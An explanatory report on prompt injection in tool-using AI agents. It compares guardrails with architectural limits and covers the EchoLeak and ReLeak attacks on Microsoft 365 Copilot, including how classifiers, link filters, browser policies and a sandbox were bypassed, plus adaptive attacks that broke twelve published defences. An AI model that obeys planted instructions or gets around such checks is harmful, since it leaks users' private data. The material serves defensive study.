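# Guardrails and architectural limits where AI models connect to data and tools

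## How models connect to data and tools, and two ways to defend the connection

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. On its own, it can only respond with text. Developers now connect models to mailboxes, file stores, web pages and company databases, and give them tools, so that they can look things up or act on a person's behalf. A model that works in steps and calls tools to carry out a task is an agent. The connections make an agent useful but also vulnerable, because strangers write much of the text it reads and can include text that changes what it does next. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

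Defences against it are of two kinds. A guardrail relies on a judgement about text or intent, which can be wrong. Examples are a standing instruction to distrust odd requests, a classifier that screens incoming mail, and training that teaches a model to refuse. An architectural constraint limits what the model can reach or do, whatever the model decides. For example, the model may lack permission to open a file, be unable to contact a network address, or not have a particular tool installed. The current dispute is over how far each kind can be relied on.

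### One request, step by step

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, describes the loop that agents typically run as six steps. When an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's unread email and reply to anything urgent, the request passes through all six.

The agent starts with two prompts: the system prompt, which holds the developer's fixed instructions, and the worker's own request. Software may then search an index of company documents and add relevant passages, such as the policy on approving invoices (developers call this retrieval-augmented generation). The model may reason in writing about what to do before it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as "list unread messages since midnight". Ordinary software, not the model, then logs in with the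 worker's credentials, fetches the messages and returns their text. That text joins the prompts in the model's context, the single stretch of text from which it computes its next output, and the loop starts again. This time the model may write the summary or produce another tool call to send a reply.

An integration boundary is a point where a model takes in data from another system or acts on one. This small errand crosses at least four. The invoice policy comes in from the index, the emails come in from the mail server, the reply goes out through the send tool, and the summary goes out to an application that displays it. If that application automatically loads an image whose address the model wrote, it makes a network request that sends whatever the address contains to the outside. A developer can build each connection by hand or use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard led by the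 AI company Anthropic. Because the protocol gives models one common format for fetching data and calling tools, as Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) explains, developers can add a new boundary with little effort.

Wang and colleagues classify what crosses these boundaries by how much it is trusted. They treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval indexes and training data as in between, because most researchers assume these are clean but some attackers have poisoned them. In the model's context, however, the invoice policy, the worker's request and a stranger's email sit in one sequence with only textual separators between them, and the model processes the sequence as a whole.

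### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its user's or operator's wishes. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to break the shop's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in content that the model reads while working for someone else.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. The paper showed that an outsider with no access to the system could steer it by leaving text where the system would later retrieve it, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker can deliver the text passively, by putting up a web page and waiting for a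 search to find it, or actively, for example by email. The paper also described an assistant much like the office worker's, one that can read mail, see personal data and send messages, and pointed out that it could pass the planted text on to its owner's contacts as a computer worm does. The attack exploits the fact that the assistant may treat a sentence from any sender as a request from its owner.

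The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory agency on computer security, published a plainer example in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C imagines a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job description. An applicant hides a line of text in the CV, the model treats it as an instruction, and the applicant gets an interview.

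Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact on the user, chiefly by leaking data or causing actions the user never intended. Such actions are possible only because agents have tools. For example, an injected instruction can make a model with email access send a message to the finance department under the worker's name, whereas a chatbot with no tools can only write the text.

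### Why a database can separate code from data

Databases once had a version of this problem, and programmers solved it. Many web applications keep their records in a database that takes commands in SQL, a formal query language. Early applications built each command by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a half-written query. A visitor who typed fragments of SQL where the form expected a name could make the database run a different query. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes the solution, the parameterised query, or prepared statement. The application first sends the database a query with a placeholder, and the database parses the query and settles its structure. The application then sends the visitor's text as a value for the placeholder. Any SQL in that text can't become a command, because the database has already parsed the query.

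*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting to one cause, the lack of any structure separating commands from data that travel in the same channel. In a buffer overflow, input spills into memory that controls the program, and in cross-site scripting, one visitor's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. Engineers brought each of these flaws under control by changing the structure, which according to the paper succeeded where detection failed. One such change was to build processors that do not execute memory set aside for data.

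David C calls it dangerous to expect the same cure to work for prompt injection, because a language model does not separate instructions from data. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A language model receives everything as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them all in the same way to predict the next token. No parser runs beforehand to fix the worker's request as the command and the emails as values. Developers can highlight the emails, train the model to give them less weight, or scan them for suspicious content, but these methods only add the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

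Researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into models. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the best-known attempt, retrains a model to rank text by its source and detect lower-ranked text that would override higher-ranked text. Red Hat puts the gains at 10 to 63 percent over the baseline, depending on the test, with a best success rate of about 95 percent, and objects that one failure in twenty is too many. A newer technique, ASIDE, rotates the numerical representation of every data token by a fixed amount, so that the application, which knows where the text came from, marks it before the model processes it. This is closer to a parameterised query than anything a prompt can do, but the model can still fail to act on the mark, whereas a database always treats parameters as data.

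David C therefore compares a language model to a "confused deputy" instead, meaning a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool the model can. If an organisation cannot accept that risk, David C adds, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

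### Guardrails

The easiest guardrail to add is a rule in the system prompt. The developer of the inbox assistant tells the model to summarise email text and never follow instructions in it. Microsoft reports that such prompts make injection less likely, and its researchers have extended the idea in a technique called Spotlighting, which also changes how the untrusted text looks. Software surrounds the text with random delimiters, puts a marker character between all its words, or encodes all of it. These changes give the model a cue for which words came from outside, but they don't prevent it from following instructions in those words.

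Classifiers run outside the model and check the text going into it or coming out. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is an input classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags an email, the application has to block the email or respond in some other way. For outputs, SC Media's summary of guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends filters that check a model's response for relevance, factual grounding and signs of manipulation before anyone relies on it. Safety training, such as the instruction hierarchy, instead builds the judgement into the model's weights.

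A model-based monitor is a second language model that reviews what the first one reads or proposes to do. Red Hat objects that text that can trick one model can also trick the model monitoring it. Monitors also have to be fast, so developers tend to pick small models, which can miss a disguised instruction that the large model decodes and follows. A monitor as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares all such guardrails to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on badly built websites but are no substitute for building the website well.

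### Architectural constraints

Constraints limit what a model can reach or change, on the assumption that it will make mistakes. Permissions are the most familiar kind. If an assistant has all of its owner's access rights, anyone who hijacks it gets them too. Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, can therefore label files by sensitivity and block its access to chosen ones.

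Another defence is to remove the tools a task doesn't need. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested a filter that had the model choose its tools from the user's request alone, before it read anything untrusted. For a request to summarise email, the model would pick the tool that reads mail, and a malicious message could not then make it use the tool that sends mail. Attack success fell to 7.5 percent. The filter cannot stop an attack that uses only the tools the task needs, which was possible in 17 percent of the test cases. The office worker who wants urgent messages answered has the same problem, because the model needs the tool that sends mail.

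A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network that running code can reach. If the assistant needs a script to open a spreadsheet attachment, it can run the script in a container that holds only the spreadsheet. Egress control sets rules on where data may leave an environment. After Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, reported that images in a model's output could carry a user's data away, Microsoft blocked the technique with a control of this kind, intended to work regardless of what the model writes. The company took similar steps against other routes, such as certain untrusted links.

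Data-flow rules are the most ambitious approach in this group. Software labels each item by its provenance, meaning where it came from and therefore how much to trust it, and keeps the label attached as the agent works. A rule might then prevent an outside sender's text from determining who receives a confidential file. Microsoft's research system FIDES works this way.

User consent belongs partly to each family. Copilot in Outlook can draft a reply, but the user has to approve and send it. This limit is architectural because the model cannot send the reply itself. However, it still depends on the user's judgement, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who must approve everything grow tired of checking.

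Most of this is old. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to computer security in the 1970s, and four ideas from that decade do most of the work:

- Least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out among their design principles in 1975, gives a component only the access that its current task needs.
- A reference monitor, from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, is a check that every access must pass. It has to be tamper-proof, and small enough for someone to verify that it works.
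- Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976, labels data by trust and secrecy, carries the labels along and blocks flows that break a rule.
- Kenneth Biba's integrity model of 1977 adds that a program which reads untrustworthy data becomes less trustworthy itself, and may no longer change anything that ranks above it.

Biba's rule fits an agent well. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, it should no longer be allowed to do anything the stranger may not do. David C quotes nearly the same principle from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing.

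Researchers draw the border between the two families differently. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) divide defences into prompt-level, filter-based and system-level ones, and they count training a model to ignore instructions in its data as system-level. Narisetty and colleagues group such training with classifiers. The useful test is whether an error by the model can undo the defence. Such an error can undo training, so training is a guardrail.

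### Lowering the chance, capping the damage

Microsoft makes the same distinction between what it calls probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to work but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, even though the underlying model behaves unpredictably. Roughly, if *p* is the probability that an injection takes hold and *D* is the damage that follows, the expected loss is *p* × *D*. Guardrails reduce *p*, while constraints reduce *D*. Security engineers call the upper limit of *D* the blast radius, meaning the most damage a hijacked component could do with its access.

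The difference matters most when an attacker can try again, because repeated attempts are more likely to get past a guardrail but cannot supply a missing send tool. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, under automated attack in coding tasks: 4.7 percent success at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63.0 percent at a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38 percent at ten and 99 percent at a hundred. Repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, presumably because some scenarios resisted every variation, but it still raised the success rate above 50 percent.

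Such a guarantee applies only to what its rule covers. An assistant that cannot send anything can still give its owner a false summary, and Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing whose planted text gets that hotel recommended every time without any forbidden action. Labels can also be wrong at the source. If the worker pastes a stranger's text into the request, a system that trusts the user's input will treat that text as trusted. And some tasks require letting untrusted text influence decisions. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who wants any meeting request in an email added to the calendar, where a stranger's text is supposed to cause an action. They regard the question of which such tasks can be secured as the deepest open problem in the field.

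### Who argues what

Few writers on this subject defend guardrails as sufficient, but security firms complain that developers build as if they were. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, September 2025), a summary of a conference talk for the security consultancy NCC Group, reports that many developers treat guardrails as a first-order control and so give attackers ways to gain privileges they should not have. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* likewise finds that many organisations confuse content filtering with secure design. These are one consultancy's impressions of its clients, who may not be typical, though Red Hat also describes guardrails as the most common mitigation in use.

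Brauchler goes further and claims that the team's architectural patterns and validation strategies "completely mitigate natural language injection attacks". David C, by contrast, tells readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. They disagree less than this suggests, because Brauchler also calls eliminating prompt injection a lost cause. In the slides for the talk, Brauchler reconciles the two statements by arguing that a developer can trust a model only as much as the least trusted input it receives, and should adjust its privileges to match. An injection may still steer the model, but the model then has no privileges worth exploiting. This is a strong argument about privileged actions, but it does not cover an injection that makes the model write a false summary, and the rule is harder to apply when a worker wants the model to send replies. In the summary, Brauchler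 bases the claim of complete mitigation on the team's survey of dozens of applications and gives no success rates, so "completely" is best read as a description of the design goal.

OWASP and the NCSC both advise layered defenses that emphasize constraints. OWASP published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 risks for language-model applications in August, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that text will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too many tools, permissions or decisions, rose from sixth place to third. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also took over the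 Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to extend the project's advice to enforcement while an agent runs.

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against it, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it. Prompt injection's place in the ranking is based more on expert judgement than on recorded incidents.

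The NCSC's advice follows a similar order. David C wants developers first to know the risk exists, then to design in safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and then to make injection harder with techniques such as marking untrusted text. The last step is to log what the agent does, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed tool calls may appear in the logs. David C doubts the value of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but keeps probabilistic ones because no deterministic method yet detects an injection.

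### How researchers measure a defence

Most of the published evidence relies on two measures. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as a given test defines it. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the defence switched on. Neither measure means much alone, because an inbox assistant that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero but can't do its job.

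AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the test that appears most often in this literature. It simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each setting also has attacker goals, such as sending money to a certain account, and places in its data where the benchmark can insert the attacker's text. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Code then checks the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well.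 It measures utility both with and without an attack.

AgentDojo scores need careful interpretation. The benchmark has grown: *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 cases in version 1.2.1, with all of the growth in the office suite, which went from 240 cases to 560. That suite now counts for much more of an average over all cases, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Some cases are also unfair to the agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows one in which the inserted text overwrites the bill the user wants paid, so no defence could complete the task. A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak model rather than a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model with no defence on a sample of the office tasks and recorded zero successful attacks.

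The most important thing to know about any score is whether the attack was fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack uses text that researchers chose before they saw the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes or optimises the text knowing how the defence works, or at least which attempts got through. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular text and little else. Many later papers used the supplied attacks anyway. Ma and colleagues found that fixed tests often overstate how well a defence works, and adaptive attacks have since succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of a group of twelve published defences.

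Those twelve were guardrails, but most published scores for architectural constraints also come from tests against injections written in advance, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. A permission check does not consider how convincing an email is, so persuasive wording helps an attacker less. The attacker can still search for a harmful action that the rules allow, but tests with a fixed set of injections do not include that search.

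## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a gap of this kind in a live product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak. A single email from a stranger could make Copilot send its user's confidential data to an outside server. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the user did not have to open the email or click on anything. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public material.

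*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's context. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email them. The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked an ordinary work question that brought it into the context. Copilot then wrote an answer that included an image's web address with confidential data in it, and the browser sent that data out when it tried to load the image.

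### Report, fix and publication

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, includes Microsoft's description of the flaw as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It also lists two severity scores, 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. The lower score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on the integrity or availability of data.

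No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's disclosure that nobody had exploited it in the wild. The evidence comes largely from Microsoft itself, though Aim knew of no victims either. Many customers were probably still exposed, because as far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

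Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Ravia calls it the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which planted text makes a model put private data into a link. Ravia counters that the earlier demonstrations either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or tightly restricted what data could leave.

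### The controls, in order

Microsoft had not left Copilot undefended. Aim's researchers had to get past three controls, and they give a reason why each one missed.

The first was a classifier meant to block indirect injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks, before the text reached the model. It depended on text written to steer a model looking different from text written for a person. Aim's email read as instructions to the employee who received it, as many office emails do. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but a harmless request to a colleague can do harm when a model with access to that colleague's files reads it. Ravia concedes that detecting such an email is inherently difficult, though not quite impossible.

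The second control was a filter on the model's answer. Copilot writes in Markdown, a simple notation that an application turns into formatted text, and the filter removed links to outside websites before the user saw them. Markdown has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter did not recognise all of them. This gave the researchers an attack that worked if the user clicked a link. The filter also missed some ways of writing images, which a browser loads automatically, so the attack no longer needed a click.

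The browser then blocked the attack because Copilot's content security policy did not list the attacker's server. Such a policy is sent with a web page and lists the domains from which the browser may load material. But the policy checked only the first destination of a request, which is safe only if approved domains do not forward requests elsewhere. The list had 29 distinct entries, several of which covered every subdomain of a large Microsoft service. The researchers found a SharePoint feature that would fetch an outside address on request, but only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service would do the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and that server contacted the attacker's.

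EchoLeak got past an architectural constraint, the content policy, as well as two guardrails that judged text, the classifier and the link filter. The content policy failed because its rule was too permissive. Web engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf. It is another case of the confused deputy problem, with an ordinary web service in the role David C gave to the language model.

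Copilot also normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the user, but the researchers' email kept Copilot from citing it. Reddy and Gujral write that what remained on the screen looked like a broken link or image.

### The common cause

Ravia argues that the bypasses matter less than what they had in common, which the disclosure calls an "LLM scope violation". This occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. A sender outside the company had no right to any internal file, but once Copilot had put the sender's email and a file into the same context, the email's text could determine what the model did with the file. Everything in that context was at risk, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had retrieved and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and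 the organisation.

The other half of the cause was a way to send data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, which ruled out the most obvious route for stolen data. But the application loaded images automatically, so the chat window could in effect send data, although no one had designed it to. Copilot therefore broke Willison's rule against combining private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel.

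### What the patch closed, and what would have closed the class

Reddy and Gujral describe two changes that Microsoft made. Copilot began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from external content, and the patches reportedly added options to restrict its use of external communications in certain contexts. The first change closes the route that Aim found, but an attacker with another way to get data out could still plant instructions in an email and have Copilot read them alongside internal files. The second change is closer to addressing the cause, but it is optional, so it protects only where someone has turned it on.

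Keeping untrusted mail out of any context that holds private data would have stopped EchoLeak and similar attacks. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting everything Copilot can retrieve into tiers by origin and answering each question from a single tier. Copilot would use internal sources by default and outside mail only when the user asked for it. If Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, they write, EchoLeak "fails by design". They also suggest wrapping external text in tags and telling the model to treat it as having no authority. They present this as part of a hard separation, but it is a much weaker measure, with the same limits as Spotlighting.

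The other change is to block automatic outbound requests once private data is in the context. The browser could be allowed to load images only from the few addresses the application needs, with no wildcard subdomains. Any other outside image could go through a proxy that fetches only addresses the application has signed. A planted instruction could still change the answer, but loading the answer would no longer send private data out. Links would need the same restrictions, or at least a warning, because a user might click one.

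Reddy and Gujral include a grid of which defences should stop which steps of the attack. In it, they favour the second approach, expecting strict browser policies and signed proxies to prevent the leak but not separation by provenance. This contradicts their statement that EchoLeak would fail by design under separation. The grid is also theoretical, since the paper's limitations section says that they ran no experiments, although one sentence refers to "our tests". The argument in their text is the better guide. An email that never shares a context with internal files cannot direct the model to them, though an outsider's text may still enter that context if an employee pastes it into an internal document.

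### The case for the filters

Keeping the tiers separate makes an office assistant much less useful. Someone preparing for a meeting with a supplier wants the supplier's latest emails compared with the contract and with colleagues' notes. An assistant that answers from one tier at a time can summarise the emails or the notes, but the employee has to compare them. Reddy and Gujral accept that Copilot might ignore relevant information under such a rule. This is the best argument for letting the tiers mix and screening what comes in. Blocking automatic requests removes much less, mainly remote images and previews.

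The filters also gave some protection. A crude injection would have triggered the classifier, according to Reddy and Gujral, and the link filter and the browser policy each blocked the researchers' first attempt. Bypassing them took specialists willing to test one approved Microsoft domain after another. Most people who plant text for AI models put in far less effort. Microsoft has counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The prompts are meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source, and freely available software makes them trivially easy to produce. Microsoft says that it keeps adding mitigations to Copilot and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked. Without a blocking rate, it is hard to know how much of that is due to filters. But a filter that stops low-effort attacks is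 worth having, provided that nobody relies on it to stop attackers as skilled as Aim's researchers.

Aim instead developed and promoted its own guardrail, which monitors running applications for scope violations. Ravia gives no test results for it, and the company had an obvious commercial interest in finding existing guardrails inadequate.

### Microsoft's defences since then

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft published an account of how it defends against indirect injection. The account does not mention EchoLeak, but its central claim is directly relevant to the flaw. Microsoft says it does not rely on blocking every injection and instead designs its systems so that a successful one causes customers no harm. It compares this with the protections that keep a memory bug in ordinary software from becoming a usable attack. Microsoft also says that when an outsider reports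 a way of getting data out, it looks for variants and tries to fix the general class of flaw.

Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, file labels and user approval make up most of the system. Alerts from Prompt Shields also go to the console where a customer's security staff watch for other attacks, so that they can connect a suspicious email with whatever happened next. Microsoft described research meant to improve the layers as well:

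- TaskTracker looks for injections in the model's internal activations instead of in its text. Wording that appears innocent to a classifier might still leave a trace there.
- LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked a set of defences. It produced over 370,000 prompts, which Microsoft released and which may ease the shortage of examples that Ravia complained about.
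- A set of design patterns, written with other companies and research institutes, aims to rule out injection in specific situations. FIDES has a similar aim.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, another attack on Copilot, which combined a prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw and could steal emails, security codes and files after one click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed it, and that Varonis called it critical while Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 because the victim had to click. According to The Next Web, SearchLeak worked against Copilot's Enterprise Search despite that tier's extra guardrails. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis followed it in August with CoSnitch, another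 chain of Copilot flaws, which Microsoft has also patched.

The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same team, which had joined Cato Networks when Cato acquired Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim never opened. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them. Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August, Microsoft had patched them all by 15 November, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

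The two differed in how the data got out. In the first, Copilot again wrote an image address with data inside it, and Microsoft's search service, Bing, fetched the image from the attacker's server. Bing's domains were already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025, so any search for variants after EchoLeak left a second approved service that would pass data on. In the second, Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's own background processing later followed the link. A browser policy has no effect on that request because it comes from a server.

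The third attack used Copilot's ability to run Python code. The code ran in a sandbox meant to have no network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block on outbound traffic was documented, but the researchers got past it and sent data directly out of the sandbox. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and fixed it first, on 17 September.

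Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in a year. That is a fair assessment of the classifier, which failed in the same role as before. The record on constraints is more mixed. A ban on automatic requests would have stopped all four of the team's attacks, but only if Microsoft had enforced it correctly in the browser, in Bing, in its document processing and in the sandbox. Each new feature that handles Copilot's output adds another place to enforce it. Gaps in enforcement are ordinary engineering faults that engineers can find and repair one by one. Microsoft has no equivalent repair for the classifier, because reliable detection remains an unsolved problem.

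## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who knew them

The classifier that missed EchoLeak and its successors is one company's product, and a better guardrail might have caught them. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences using knowledge of how each one worked. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

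### The twelve defences

Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material out of a model. Nasr and colleagues group the defences by method:

- Three use prompting. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds wording that an optimiser has tuned against known attacks.
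- Three use training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune a model on examples of attacks.
- Four are classifiers that screen text: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two depend on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a trivial task together with the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model fails to do the task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of planted instructions.

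All twelve defences judge text or a model's reaction to it, and none deterministically restricts the agent's actions. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, such as AgentDojo's tool filter and CaMeL, because most of the test attacks were bound to fail against them. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. A fair test would need tasks in which what the agent reads has to influence what it does next. The study therefore provides no evidence about constraints on actions, although Narisetty and colleagues later ran a small adaptive test of one permission system, Progent, which withstood the attacks.

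### How the attacks adapted

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write the next ones. In the search attack, one language model rewrote promising texts and another graded them, for up to 800 tries per case. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the model that proposed the texts was trained on the scores. A third method used the target model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help the attack. The team used it only against RPO because it considers such methods unreliable for text.

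The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was switched on.

Some of the automated attacks had advantages that a real outsider would lack. Against the classifiers, for example, the search attack received the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues justify this with the standard security assumption that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how many resources that would take. The results are best read as a worst case, but the competitors had much less information and still beat every challenge.

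### Results

The table covers the seven defences the team tested in AgentDojo on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The supplied attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Success of supplied attack | Success of search attack | Median tries to first success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
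| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The two prompting defences did not reduce the agent's utility and did little to stop the attacker. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did undefended. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would resist attacks as well if someone tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

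The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96 percent. Attacks generated with reinforcement learning succeeded in 98 percent of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. To beat Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a different task, such as sorting spam when the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

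The successful texts exploited different kinds of trust. Some presented the attacker's action as a step that the user's task required. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the task, does not contradict that claim. The trained models often followed text that imitated a message from the system's operator. The classifiers let through text that read like routine office administration, much as Microsoft's classifier had let through Aim's email. The search found texts that got past MELON by taking effect in the real run but not in the comparison run.

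People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search ran only once. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent.

The competition also showed that a defence can block nearly every attempt and still be beaten many times. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1 percent to 0.4 percent, but across all models competitors still produced 69 successful injections against it. With some defences, the share was higher than without them. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 28.8 to 43.7 percent with Spotlighting on, probably because of who entered which challenge and how often rather than any harm done by Spotlighting.

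### What a fixed test set measures

Developers often train or tune their defences on attacks like those in a fixed test, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the defence has learned to recognise known attacks. The study's clearest example of a misleadingly low rate is OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, tested with no added defence. The search attack succeeded against it in 75 percent of cases, while AgentDojo's supplied attack never succeeded. A developer who ran only the supplied attack might conclude that the model was immune.

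Researchers had already learned this from image recognition. Training a model on a fixed set of doctored images gave little protection against new ones, but generating fresh attacks against the model throughout its training helped.

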